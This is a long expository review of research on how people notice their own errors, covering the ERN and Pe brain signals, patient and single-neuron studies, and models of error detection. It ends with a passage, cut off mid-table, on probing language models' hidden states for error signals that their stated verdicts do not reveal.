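Shalgi and Deouell raise a more basic objection. A small sample can hide a difference between reported and unreported errors, but it can't explain why most of the experiments that found no such difference still found a larger ERN after unreported errors than after correct responses. They are right, but half-noticed errors could explain that larger ERN. Together, small samples and half-noticed errors could account for the usual results without any unconscious signal.

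However, the reporting criterion does not clearly explain why some experiments found a difference and others did not. Shalgi and Deouell found that people reported similar shares of their errors in both groups of experiments, and that nothing in the designs would have made people systematically more reluctant to report errors in one group. They think the experiments happened to include different proportions of confident and hesitant people. That is possible but hard to test without confidence ratings from the older studies.

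### Estimating the mixture

Wang and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check on how many half-noticed errors would be needed. Its 31 participants judged every response and reported 81% of their errors. The researchers measured the ERN in the usual way and again after filtering the recordings to keep only theta rhythms.

| Mean voltage (microvolts) | Reported errors | Unreported errors | Correct responses | Unreported effect as a share of reported effect |
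|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pe | 3.83 | −0.72 | −3.58 | 39% |
| ERN | −1.32 | −1.09 | 0.24 | 85% |
| ERN, theta rhythms only | −1.18 | −0.70 | −0.15 | 53% |

The last column shows the difference between unreported errors and correct responses as a percentage of the difference between reported errors and correct responses. If every unreported error was either fully noticed, with the same signals as a reported error, or fully missed, with the same signals as a correct response, all three percentages should be the same, apart from noise. On that assumption, the Pe suggests that people noticed about 39% of the errors they didn't report.

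The theta result of 53% fits the mixture's prediction well. The ordinary ERN, at 85%, is larger than predicted, but only by about 1.6 standard errors. The estimate is imprecise partly because each person had only about 22 unreported errors to average. So half-noticed errors could account for the whole ERN on unreported errors in this experiment, although the ordinary ERN is weak evidence that they don't. The calculation assumes that the Pe appears only when people notice an error, and it leaves out intermediate cases, such as a faint doubt with a full ERN and a small Pe.

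Wang and colleagues conclude that early error processing contributes to noticing, and that faster brain rhythms hide this in the ordinary ERN. Their evidence for a difference in theta is weaker than it looks. They tested three frequency bands, and only theta differed between reported and unreported errors (p = .032). They also measured the strength of the theta rhythm, which rose by 17% on reported errors and 6% on unreported ones (p < .001). But they chose the time window and frequencies by finding where the two kinds of error differed, which makes a small p-value much easier to get. A theta cycle also lasts 125 to 250 milliseconds, so filtering spreads activity over time, and some of the difference may come from after the ERN.

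The typing experiment is harder to explain as a mixture. With the screen blank, unreported errors produced a noisy ERN but no Pe, which suggests that the typists had half noticed few of them. Together with the Amsterdam result, this makes it more likely than not that slips can produce an ERN without being noticed at all. But this is not as well established as many papers from the 2000s assumed, because those experiments didn't ask people how sure they were. Shalgi and Deouell did ask, but the errors their participants confidently missed may not have been slips.

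## Can a person notice an error without the early brain signal?

People might be able to notice an error without an ERN, even if the ERN never occurred without noticing. In Shalgi and Deouell's betting experiment, people who confidently missed an error showed no extra ERN, but this doesn't show that people need an ERN to notice an error. To test that, researchers need errors that people notice but that produce no ERN. Such errors are hard to find because people usually notice an error by realising what they should have done, and the ERN seems to depend on the same knowledge.

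### Knowing that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one

Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser (2018), in *Errors can elicit an error positivity*, avoided this problem with a task in which people could know their response was wrong without knowing which response was right. These errors produced a Pe but no ERN. Di Gregorio (2019), in *Error-Related Brain Activity Reflects Independent Systems in Human Error Monitoring*, adds that they also lacked the usual increase in theta rhythms, which may be a more sensitive measure. But the researchers didn't ask people whether they had noticed their errors.

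Dumsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with that question added. Their 33 participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three keys for the middle letter. Each key stood for two letters. The six surrounding letters were identical and always belonged to a different key from the middle one. The researchers told participants that answering with the surrounding letters was always an error.

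On two thirds of the trials, the middle letter stayed on the screen for 133 or 250 milliseconds before a mask of scrambled letter parts replaced it. On the other third, the mask appeared with no middle letter before it. Suppose P and W belong to the first key, M and V to the second, and X and K to the third, and someone sees a mask with three Ps on either side. The second and third keys are equally good guesses, but the first must be wrong. After each response, people pressed another key to say that it was correct, that it was an error, or that they didn't know.

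The results below come from 21 participants. The voltages are differences from correct responses to letters visible for 133 milliseconds. They include only the errors that people reported as errors and the guesses they said they were unsure about.

| Trials with no middle letter | Key for the surrounding letters (always wrong) | Either of the other keys (a guess) |
|---|---|---|
| People called it an error | 81.6% | 2.9% |
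| People were unsure | 17.7% | 93.0% |
| ERN (microvolts) | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Pe (microvolts) | 2.43 | 1.54 |

People reported these errors about as often as they did when the middle letter was visible (84.0%). The errors produced a clear Pe but no measurable ERN (p = .75).

The choice of baseline affects this result. Nobody can respond correctly to a missing letter, so the researchers had to use correct responses from other trials as the baseline. They chose the 133-millisecond trials because those were the most similar. When they used the 250-millisecond trials instead, the ERN grew to −0.55 microvolts and became significant (p = .011). Dumsky and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two sets of correct responses. That is probably right, but it doesn't establish which set is the better baseline.

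Even with the 133-millisecond baseline, the 95% confidence interval for the ERN without a letter runs from about −0.6 to 0.4 microvolts. This excludes an ERN as large as the one for the same kind of error when the letter was visible for 250 milliseconds (−1.88), but barely excludes one as large as that at 133 milliseconds (−0.69). In a direct comparison, the ERN without a letter was not significantly smaller than the one at 133 milliseconds (p = .21). The researchers also tested whether the ERN changed across the three conditions differently from the Pe, which stayed about the same, and the result fell just short of significance (p = .054).

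The comparison between errors and guesses in the table is more convincing, because it doesn't need any correct responses. The screen was the same in both cases, and the ERN did not differ significantly (p = .92). But people called one kind of response an error and were unsure about the other, and the Pe was larger on the errors (p = .026). Even if both kinds of response produced a small ERN, people could not have used it to tell which were wrong.

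The other 12 participants reported fewer than 40% of their errors when the letter was missing, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The remaining participants are still enough to show that some people notice errors without an ERN, but we can't assume that everyone does.

These 12 people noticed ordinary errors about as often as the others, so they weren't simply reluctant to report errors. When the letter was missing, their errors also produced a smaller Pe. A stricter reporting criterion wouldn't explain the smaller Pe, because it changes which errors people report, not the average evidence across all errors. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that these participants may have relied on knowing the right response, and therefore on the ERN. They may also have lost track of the rule about the surrounding letters, or not realised which key they had pressed. With only 12 people,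 it's hard to tell which of these happened.

Dumsky and colleagues accept that people inferred their errors, which may not be the same as detecting them. People had to know which key they had pressed and apply a rule, much as a driver who passes a "no entry" sign knows that they have taken a wrong turning without knowing the right one. But the Pe appeared within the usual half second, before people were asked about their response. The pattern analysis by Di Gregorio and colleagues also indicated that this Pe relied on the same brain activity as the Pe on ordinary errors. So the inference is fast and seems to lead into the same later process.

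These errors also show that people can notice some errors caused by missing information. The participants lacked the information they needed to respond correctly, but they had separate information that one of the responses was wrong.

### Judging a response to a number one did not see

A person can also be unaware of the stimulus, which is different from being unaware of the error. In *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013) distinguish three reasons why people miss an error. They may not realise what they did, as when their eyes jump the wrong way. They may see the stimulus but be confused about which response is right. Or they may not see the stimulus.

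Charles and colleagues studied the last case. They showed people a digit for 16 milliseconds and then surrounded its position with letters, which often made the digit invisible. The delay between digit and letters varied from 16 to 100 milliseconds, and a sixth of the trials had no digit. People pressed one key if the digit was smaller than 5 and another if it was larger. They then said whether they had seen a digit and whether they thought their response was an error, guessing if necessary. In the first experiment, an unpleasant sound followed any response that took longer than 550 milliseconds. The second experiment put less pressure on speed. The final analysis of each experiment included 13 participants.

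Errors produced an ERN when people had seen the digit, but no detectable ERN in either experiment when they hadn't (p = .59 and .98). With so few people, failing to detect an ERN is weak evidence that there was none, but the ERN was also significantly smaller on unseen trials than on seen ones (p = .012 and .007). Unseen digits tended to have shorter delays, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. In the first experiment, among trials with the same 50-millisecond delay, there was an ERN when people saw the digit and none when they didn't.

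Despite this, people's guesses about their errors on unseen trials were better than chance. The researchers measured this with meta-d′, which converts how well people judged their own responses into the d′ they should have had in the number task if they had used the same information for both. A meta-d′ of zero means that their judgements were no better than chance. On unseen trials with delays of 33 or 50 milliseconds, meta-d′ was above zero in both experiments.

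In the first experiment, people responded to unseen digits no better than chance, yet they were slightly better than chance at judging whether those responses were correct. They had to respond quickly but could take their time over the judgement. If a faint trace of the digit was still building up when they pressed the key, it could have informed the judgement without helping the response.

The experiment shows that some information about errors can reach a person's judgement without a measurable ERN, since the ERN was missing even on the unseen trials that people judged correctly. But it is weak evidence that these people noticed their errors, because they had to choose an answer even when they felt they were guessing.

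The brain may still have responded early to these errors. Charles and colleagues also recorded magnetic fields outside the head and estimated where the activity came from. They found a small response in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex to errors on unseen digits.

Nor does the missing ERN show that the ERN requires noticing, since these were missing-information errors, like those with the faint letters.

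In later work with the same kind of task, Charles (2014) could work out the required response from brain recordings only when people had seen the digit. Using a model with separate conscious and unconscious routes, Charles concluded that explicitly detecting an error requires a conscious representation of the right response. If taken as a general rule, this conflicts with the experiment by Dumsky and colleagues, in which people reported most of their errors even though there was no right response to represent. The number task couldn't have revealed this because it has only two keys, so anyone who knows that one is wrong also knows that the other is right. Separating these two kinds of knowledge requires at least three keys.

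### Patients with a weak early signal

Studies of people with brain damage can also test whether noticing an error requires the ERN. Earlier studies found a much smaller ERN in patients with damage to the front of the cingulate cortex, but didn't measure whether they noticed their errors. Another study found that patients with damage in this area noticed their errors normally, but it didn't record EEG. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, measured both the ERN and whether people noticed their errors in the same patients.

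They tested seven men whose burst blood vessels had damaged this region and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They compared these patients with seven healthy men and seven men with brain damage outside the frontal lobes. Participants pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed. On either side of it were other arrows, which often pointed the opposite way. Half a second after pressing the key, participants said "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong) to judge their response.

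| | Frontal damage | Healthy | Other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage on errors (microvolts) | −3.67 | −4.39 | −6.14 |
| Voltage on correct responses (microvolts) | −1.89 | 5.23 | 4.43 |
| Difference (the ERN) | −1.79 | −9.62 | −10.6 |
| Ability to tell errors from correct responses (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 97.7 | 99.0 | 97.7 |

In the patients with frontal damage, the early signal differed between errors and correct responses by less than a fifth of the usual amount, yet they noticed their errors as well as the others did. Their Pe was not measurably smaller either, though a comparison between groups of seven could detect only a large difference.

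The ERN voltage on errors was about the same in all three groups. In the patients, however, the voltage on correct responses had become almost as negative as on errors, so their brains no longer distinguished well between the two. Maier and colleagues point out that if this negative voltage were enough to make people notice an error, the patients should have called many of their correct responses wrong, and they didn't.

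The experiment's main weakness is that the task was easy to judge. All three groups could tell nearly all of their errors from their correct responses, so even if the ERN normally helps people notice errors, losing it would probably have had little measurable effect on this task. The remaining difference of −1.79 microvolts might also have been enough for people to notice their errors. The result is good evidence that people don't need a normal-sized ERN to notice obvious errors, but it is weak evidence about errors that are harder to judge.

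After an error, the error rate fell by 3.7 and 3.5 percentage points in the two comparison groups but rose by 1.8 points in the patients, though this increase was well within the noise. The patients slowed down after errors as much as the others did. Maier and colleagues conclude that the early signal helps people adjust their behaviour, even though they can notice errors without it. This conclusion rests on only six patients, because the seventh corrected every error and the researchers left him out of this comparison. The damage may also have affected accuracy in ways unrelated to the ERN.

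### Feeling an error before making it

People who make errors in fast tasks often say they knew the response was wrong before they finished making it. This is odd if people only notice errors at the time of the Pe, a few hundred milliseconds after the response. Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser (2022), in *Early correlates of error-related brain activity predict subjective timing of error awareness*, asked 32 people to classify each response in an arrow task as correct or as an error, and to say whether they had noticed each error before pressing the key, only afterwards, or at a time they couldn't identify.

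People noticed more than 90% of their errors and said they had noticed 57% of these before the key press. In the 27 people with enough errors of both kinds, the ERN peaked 55 milliseconds after the response for errors they felt they had noticed early and 78 milliseconds after it for errors they felt they had noticed late (p = .008). The size of the ERN did not differ significantly. Responses were no faster on the errors they felt they had noticed early, so response speed does not explain the earlier peak.

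The ERN peaked after the key press in both cases, so when people noticed an error before pressing the key, the peak can't be the moment they noticed it. Di Gregorio and colleagues suggest that people become aware of the error around the time of the Pe, but that the brain backdates this experience to the first sign of an error. An earlier ERN would then make people feel they had noticed the error earlier, so the ERN would affect what they believe about their error without being the moment they notice it.

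The evidence for the shift in timing is fairly thin. The researchers found it after subtracting the signal for correct responses from the signal for errors. Without this subtraction, the peaks came at 43 and 52 milliseconds, and the difference was not significant. In his 2019 thesis, Di Gregorio had reported a version of this study that compared the size of the ERN. The size did not depend on when people felt they had noticed the error, and he took this as evidence that the ERN and noticing were independent. The article found the effect in the ERN's timing instead. Since researchers can measure an ERN in several ways, one of them will sometimes show a difference by chance, so the result needs repeating.

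### One source of evidence among several

If noticing an error depends on the total evidence for it, as in the account by Desender and colleagues, the ERN can affect noticing without being necessary for it. The early process behind the ERN would be one source of evidence. Others could include seeing or feeling which key one pressed, remembering a rule, and bodily changes such as a slower heartbeat.

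Suppose a person reports an error when the evidence reaches 10 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how the results could fit together:

| Error | Early signal | Other evidence | Total | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful error, normal early signal | 5 | 6 | 11 | Yes |
| Doubtful error, weak early signal | 1 | 6 | 7 | No |
| Obvious error, weak early signal | 1 | 13 | 14 | Yes |
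| Missing letter, known rule | 0 | 12 | 12 | Yes |

In this example, the early signal determines whether the person notices a doubtful error, but makes no difference when the other evidence is strong enough. The patients in the arrow task would be in the third row, and the participants who saw only a mask would be in the fourth. This would also help explain why the ERN is larger on noticed errors in some experiments but not in others. As Dumsky and colleagues suggest, people may rely on the early signal in some tasks and on other evidence in others.

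The same results could occur even if the ERN contributed nothing to noticing errors. Di Gregorio argues in his thesis that missing information can weaken both the ERN and noticing. He also cites a 2016 experiment in which a larger ERN accompanied a smaller Pe, which is hard to explain if the ERN is the main source of evidence for an error.

Dumsky and colleagues' trials with a visible letter suggest that the ERN contributes at most modestly to noticing errors, at least in their task. When the letter was visible for 133 milliseconds instead of 250, the ERN shrank by more than two thirds, from −1.75 to −0.55 microvolts, but the share of errors that people reported fell only from 89% to 81%. Even this small drop might have occurred because people saw the letter less clearly. A better test would be to give patients with a weak ERN a task in which healthy people notice only about half of their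 errors. If the ERN contributes to noticing, the patients should miss more errors than people with similar damage elsewhere in the brain, even when both groups see the stimuli equally well.

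## How can a system detect an error it has just made?

A system seems to need the right answer to detect its own error, but if it had that answer, it would presumably have given it. Theories of error detection address this problem by proposing that the system judges a response using different information from what it used to produce it. Better information may arrive too late to change the response but in time to judge it, or the brain may process the same situation in two ways at once and act on only one of the results.

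### Comparing the response with the intention

The simplest proposal is that the brain compares what it did with what it should have done. When it sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy and goes on processing the stimulus until it identifies the correct response. If the correct response differs from the copy, the mismatch produces the ERN.

Suppose someone has to press the key that matches the middle arrow in a row. The middle arrow points right and its neighbours point left, and the person presses the left key after 300 milliseconds. At 350 milliseconds, the brain finishes separating the middle arrow from its neighbours and identifies the correct response as "right", which doesn't match its copy of the "left" command it sent to the hand. The brain can detect this mismatch quickly because the copy exists as soon as the command leaves the brain, before the person feels or sees the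 movement.

The comparison fails if either piece of information is missing or wrong, as it was for people who misread the faint letters. So the theory predicts an ERN after slips but not after most errors caused by missing information. It doesn't predict whether people will notice an error, because it doesn't require a mismatch to reach whatever process produces reports.

Some theories of speech hold that speakers catch their errors by listening to what they say, aloud or silently, and consciously and deliberately comparing it with what they meant. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* argues that these theories can't explain an ERN on unnoticed errors. The objection is good if the errors really were unnoticed, but it may be weaker if they were half-noticed.

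### Conflict between responses

The brain may be able to detect an error without comparing anything with a correct answer. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposed that the brain monitors conflict in its own processing to judge when to take more care. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) applied this idea to the ERN, defining response conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, such as pressing left and pressing right.

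In a simple version, conflict is the product of the two activations, each between 0 and 1. Just after an error, the wrong response is still active at 0.6, say, while continued processing of the stimulus has raised the right one to 0.8. After a correct response, continued processing strengthens the response already made, so its activation might be 0.9 and the other's 0.1:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48 \quad \text{after an error}, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \quad \text{after a correct response}$$

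A process that only multiplies these numbers can separate errors from correct responses without information about which key the person pressed or which was right. In Yeung and colleagues' simulation of such a network, the conflict after a response was enough to detect errors reliably.

Conflict can also be high before a correct response. Misleading arrows might push the wrong response's activation to 0.4 while the right one's is at 0.5, which gives a conflict of 0.20 before the person presses the correct key. The theory therefore predicts a negative voltage before correct responses on hard trials and after errors. The first is a known signal called the N2, and Yeung and colleagues confirmed their predictions about both signals in a new experiment.

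If the stimulus is too faint to activate the right response, conflict stays low. An error with activations of 0.6 and 0.2 produces a conflict of 0.12, hardly more than a correct response does. So this theory also predicts a small ERN when information is missing. The calculation doesn't depend on noticing the error, but people could infer an error partly from conflict.

### An outcome worse than expected

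In *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, Holroyd and Coles (2002) connect the ERN with learning from rewards. Cells in the midbrain release more dopamine when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. On their account, an error reduces dopamine release, and the reduction produces the ERN when it reaches the anterior cingulate cortex.

The ERN comes before any feedback. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe a network model by Holroyd and his colleagues that accounts for this timing. Through practice, the network learns a value for each combination of situation and response. Once it has learned that pressing left for a right-pointing arrow leads to a bad outcome, the expected value drops as soon as it makes that response.

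Suppose a correct response earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point, and a person is right 90% of the time. Before responding, they can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. A wrong key press lowers the expectation to −1, a drop of 1.8, while a correct one raises it by 0.2. If the person were right 60% of the time, the expectation would start at 0.2 and an error would lower it by only 1.2. The theory therefore predicts a larger ERN when errors are rarer.

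It also explains a similarity that Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*. In people, feedback that reveals a failure produces a negative voltage whose distribution over the scalp overlaps with that of the ERN. An outcome worse than expected could produce both signals.

All three theories agree about most of the errors in the experiments so far, which is why comparing noticed with unnoticed errors has done little to decide between them:

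| Error | Comparison | Conflict | Learned value | ERN in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking towards a visible flash | Large | Large | Large | Clear, even if unnoticed |
| Wrong key for an unseen digit | None | Small | None | Not detectable |
| Key for the surrounding letters, with no middle letter | None | Small | Possibly large | Not detectable with the main baseline |

The last row may count against the learning theory. In Dumsky and colleagues' experiment, the key for the surrounding letters was always wrong, so a system that learns values should learn to predict a bad outcome from pressing it. But the researchers told participants the rule, and knowing a rule may not give the brain the learned values the theory requires.

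### A fast route and a slow route

The comparison theory doesn't explain how the brain can prepare the wrong response while working out the right one. In *Decoding the Dynamics of Action, Intention, and Error Detection*, Charles, King and Dehaene (2014) test a model in which two routes process the stimulus in parallel. A fast, unconscious route links the stimulus directly to a movement. A slower, more accurate route applies the instructions and produces a conscious intention. Whichever route first gathers enough evidence triggers the response. When people hurry, this is often the fast route, and they can detect an error once the slow route produces a different answer.

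If this is right, the brain should represent the required response even while the person makes the wrong one. The researchers looked for it in brain recordings from the task in which people judged briefly flashed digits. Only six of the 13 participants had made enough errors with both hands for this analysis. For each of the six, the researchers trained classifiers to identify, from the recording of a single trial, where the digit had appeared, which hand pressed, which hand should have pressed, and whether the response was correct.

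The classifiers decoded the digit's position and the hand that pressed whether or not the person had seen the digit. They decoded the required hand and the accuracy of the response in all six people when the digit was seen, but did no better than chance on average when it was unseen. The pattern was the same in the four people who had enough trials with the same 33-millisecond delay between digit and mask, so differences in the display don't explain it.

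The evidence for the model is weaker on error trials, which are its most important test. On correct trials, the required hand is also the pressing hand, so only errors can show that the brain represents both responses separately. On error trials alone, the classifier for the required hand was not reliably better than chance over the whole trial. At individual moments, it succeeded in three of the six people, between about 430 and 530 milliseconds after the digit.

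Charles and colleagues also tested whether the brain compares the required response with the one being made. They turned each classifier's output into a number from −1 (certainly left) to 1 (certainly right) and multiplied the number for the pressing hand by the number for the required hand. For example, outputs of 0.7 and −0.6 give a product of −0.42, and a negative product suggests that the two responses differed. In all six people, the lower the product, the more strongly the accuracy classifier indicated an error.

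This correlation would probably appear even if the brain never compared the pressing hand with the required hand. An error in this task is by definition a trial on which the two differ, so any three classifiers that beat chance at identifying the pressing hand, the required hand, and whether the response was correct would tend to agree with one another. The order of events is more informative. Before the key press, the classifiers could first identify the pressing hand, then the required hand, and finally whether the response was an error, each about 50 milliseconds after the last.

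According to *The Error-Related Negativity, Self-Monitoring, and Consciousness*, the ERN reflects a comparison between an unconscious representation of the action and a conscious representation of the intention. Under this model, people would need to know what they meant to do, but not what they did, for an error to produce an ERN. This fits the results from the students in Amsterdam, who knew where to look but not where their eyes had gone, and the missing ERN for unseen digits. But the trials with no middle letter show that the model can't be a complete theory of noticing.

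People's judgements about unseen digits are slightly better than chance, which also needs another explanation. Charles and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the brain makes a rough statistical estimate of its accuracy. A response is more likely to be right when the evidence strongly favours it, so the strength of the evidence can indicate accuracy. Such an estimate would be better than chance over many trials but couldn't identify a particular response as wrong with much certainty.

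### Evidence that builds up until the person reports it

These theories mainly concern the ERN. The leading explanation of the Pe, introduced earlier, is that evidence of an error builds up until it reaches a boundary. Suppose the boundary is 10 units. If evidence arrives at 40 units per second, the person reports the error after 250 milliseconds, and at 20 units per second, after 500 milliseconds. If it arrives at only 8 units per second and the next trial starts after one second, the person doesn't report the error, but there is still a small Pe.

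*Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* bases this account largely on a 2015 experiment by Peter Murphy and colleagues. People pressed a button as soon as they realised they had made an error. The Pe rose faster when they reported the error sooner, reached about the same height before every report, and peaked at about the time of the report. A running total with a fixed boundary should have all three properties. In a second experiment, people still produced a Pe when they didn't report their errors, so the signal doesn't depend on pressing the button. However, these people may still have noticed their errors.

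In the same experiment, theta rhythms over the front of the head were stronger on errors that people went on to report, and the Pe rose faster when these rhythms were stronger. Conflict between responses may produce the rhythms, so it could be one source of the accumulated evidence of an error, alongside memory of the stimulus and feedback from the body.

On this account, averaging the Pe from the moment of the error, as most experiments have done, is misleading. If the signal peaks 250 milliseconds after one error and 500 after another, the average contains two half-sized bumps instead of one full-sized peak. Klein and colleagues warn that patients who take longer to notice their errors could therefore seem to have a weaker Pe than healthy people when the signal is only later. They credit Murphy's 2012 work with dealing with this problem.

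Other researchers think the Pe results from noticing the error or reflects the experience of noticing it. Dhar and colleagues, for example, interpret it as conscious awareness of the error. This could be true even though the average Pe rises gradually before people report the error. If people noticed each error suddenly, at times that varied from trial to trial, averaging the sudden jumps would produce a slow rise.

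The other evidence is also open to both readings. When Steinhauser and Yeung paid people to report errors more freely, the Pe on reported errors became smaller. The boundary may have been lower, or people may have reported more errors they hadn't really noticed. In an experiment by Boldt and Yeung, the Pe was largest when people were certain they had been wrong and shrank as they became more confident. A gradual build-up of evidence would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of noticed and unnoticed errors in different proportions.

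The build-up account is probably better, because it also predicts how the speed of the rise relates to the time of the report, and it explains a small Pe on unreported errors without further assumptions. To rule out sudden noticing, researchers would need to show that single errors often produce a Pe of intermediate size, which is hard because EEG signals are so noisy.

Researchers also don't know whether the brain continues the original decision or starts a separate tally of evidence for an error. *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* compares the two accounts in simulations of 5,000 decisions, and they produce nearly the same pattern of confidence and error reports. The Pe is evidence for a separate tally, because it grows with evidence against the response and stays small when the evidence supports the response. The review suggests testing this by leaving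 the stimulus on the screen after the response. If the Pe reflects a separate tally, it should rise only when the new evidence contradicts the choice.

### How a second sample can contradict the first

Fleming and Daw describe mathematically what a system needs to conclude that it was wrong. Their central idea is that judging one's own decision is like judging someone else's. The judge has some evidence of their own and sees what the other person chose, but can't see the evidence behind that choice.

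Suppose the truth is equally likely to be +1 or −1, which could represent dots on a screen moving right or left. The system receives one sample, the truth plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses +1 if the sample is above zero and −1 otherwise. A separate process then judges the choice using a second sample, $x$, whose noise is independent of the first but has the same standard deviation.

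Say the system chose +1. The choice is itself evidence, because the system chooses +1 on 84.1% of occasions when the truth is +1 and on 15.9% when it is −1. The second sample adds its own evidence. If the truth is +1, the values of $x$ form a bell curve centred on +1, and if it is −1, a bell curve centred on −1. Dividing the height of the first curve at $x$ by the height of the second gives

$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}} = e^{2x}$$

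Since the two samples are independent once the truth is fixed, the two pieces of evidence multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = e^{2x} \times \frac{0.841}{0.159}$$

If the second sample is −1.5, the first factor is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and the odds are 0.264. The probability that the choice was right is then 0.264 / 1.264, or about 0.21. The system chose +1 but can now conclude that the answer was probably −1.

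This is impossible if both samples are the same. The system then chooses +1 only when the sample is positive, and a positive sample always favours +1. Its confidence is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|x|}}$$

which equals one half when $x$ is zero and is higher everywhere else. A sample of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.525, so the system can tell that it was nearly guessing but can never conclude that it was wrong. With more than two options, confidence can fall below one half, but no other option can come out ahead.

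A system with only one sample can still catch errors by flagging its least confident choices, but with more false alarms. A system with two independent samples that flags every choice in which its confidence is below one half would catch about 57% of its errors and wrongly flag about 3% of its correct choices. A system with one sample would have to flag about 17% of its correct choices to catch the same share of errors.

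Even the system with two samples misses 43% of its errors. When it wrongly chooses +1 and misses the error, the second sample averages about −0.1, compared with an average of +1 when that choice is right. An observer who recorded the second sample would therefore find a clear difference between unnoticed errors and correct responses. So a system doesn't need a special unconscious detector to produce an error signal when it fails to notice the error.

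The second sample also becomes less useful when its noise is correlated with that of the first, because the two samples are then more likely to be wrong in the same way. At a correlation of 0.6, the system detects only about 30% of its errors, even though the second sample is as accurate as before.

The model makes the unusual prediction that people should judge their accuracy better after responding than before, because their own choice is evidence. Fleming and Daw found support for this in other researchers' published anagram experiment, in which confidence ratings were more accurate when people gave them after deciding. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports the same advantage in two further experiments. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a choice, but only one of these two experiments found that. These results suggest that people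 use their own actions as evidence, though they don't show that the brain performs the model's calculation.

### Single neurons that respond to errors

EEG can't show whether error signals come from cells that respond specifically to errors. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures start, and researchers can use these electrodes to record from single neurons while the patients do a task. Fu and colleagues compare such recordings with similar ones from macaque monkeys.

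In both species, some neurons in the middle of the frontal lobe change their firing rate after errors, most strongly about 100 milliseconds after the wrong movement. The change is tied to the movement and comes before any feedback, so it isn't just a response to something the person or animal sees. Some of these neurons fire more after errors than after correct responses, and others fire less. In people, those that fire less make up 40% of the error neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area, towards the top of the brain, and 26% of those in the cingulate cortex below it.

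These neurons probably help to produce the ERN. In people, when the ERN recorded inside the brain is larger, error neurons fire faster but other neurons nearby do not. The signal also appears at about 100 milliseconds in the upper region and at about 130 in the cingulate. In one human study that recorded from both regions, the cingulate signal appeared only when the upper region had already produced one. Fu and colleagues conclude that the upper region detects the error and passes the information on.

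Recordings from human cingulate cortex show neurons that fire during conflict before a person responds, but researchers have found no such neurons in macaques that had to cancel a planned movement or ignore a distractor. Since macaques have error neurons and an ERN, detecting errors may not require dedicated conflict neurons. This is only weak evidence against the conflict theory, because the theory attributes the ERN to conflict after the response, not before it.

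The macaque recordings show that a brain can compute an error signal without having language or reporting the error. They can't show whether the monkeys noticed their errors, because the experiments gave them no way to report them. Fu and colleagues propose that the mechanism is "not conditional on awareness", but they base this on human experiments that found an ERN on unnoticed errors, so their proposal depends on those findings being correct.

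Animals can give something like a report of their confidence in a choice. A monkey can decline to bet on a choice it has just made, and a rat can stop waiting for a reward it no longer expects. Researchers have found neurons in the frontal cortex whose activity varies with each of these behaviours. If error neurons still responded when a monkey made an error and then bet heavily that it had been right, that would be much better evidence that an error signal can occur without the animal noticing the error.

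Nobody has yet found single neurons that behave like the Pe. Neurons that gradually increase their firing while an animal makes a decision usually stop firing soon after it responds, when the evidence for an error should be building up. So the account of the Pe as a running total of this evidence still rests on scalp recordings and models.

### Which computations need a report?

A network could carry out all of these computations without reporting anything. The network that Yeung and colleagues simulated had no reporting step, but its errors could still be detected from the conflict between its responses. A comparison needs two candidate responses and a measure of their difference, while a learned value only has to change when the network responds. In the account that treats the Pe as a growing total, the report comes after the total has built up. Only the view that noticing produces the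 Pe requires noticing to come before the signal, and even that view doesn't require the person to say anything.

People can also correct an error without reporting it, as the eye-movement and typing experiments showed. Ficarella, Rochet and Burle found in *Becoming aware of subliminal responses* that people corrected all their near-errors, in which the muscles of the wrong hand tense but don't produce a response, yet were poor at noticing them. The perfect correction rate isn't surprising, since an uncorrected near-error would have become an ordinary error.

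To detect its own error, a network needs information that could contradict its response, and adding a reporting step wouldn't supply it. That information could come from a second path with partly independent noise, further processing after the response, or learned knowledge of which responses tend to be wrong in which situations. A language model could in principle have any of these, because it has many layers, can process its own answer after producing it, and learns from vast numbers of examples.

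## Do language models carry signals of errors they do not admit?

Researchers test whether a language model holds information that contradicts its own answer by comparing its verdict on that answer with a probe's prediction from the model's hidden states. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the verdicts do, the hidden states contain an error signal that the model does not report.

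### Asking the model and reading its hidden states

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed each model a question with an answer it had just produced and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They then measured the probability the model gave to (A). Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, were better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. But unless the prompt included worked examples, the probabilities mostly stayed close to 50%.

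Two years later, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared this method with linear probes on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had usually probed the last token of a response, which may come several sentences after the answer. Orgad and colleagues instead probed the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city." This made the probes considerably more accurate. The AUROCs below are for Mistral-7b-instruct.

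| | Trivia | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
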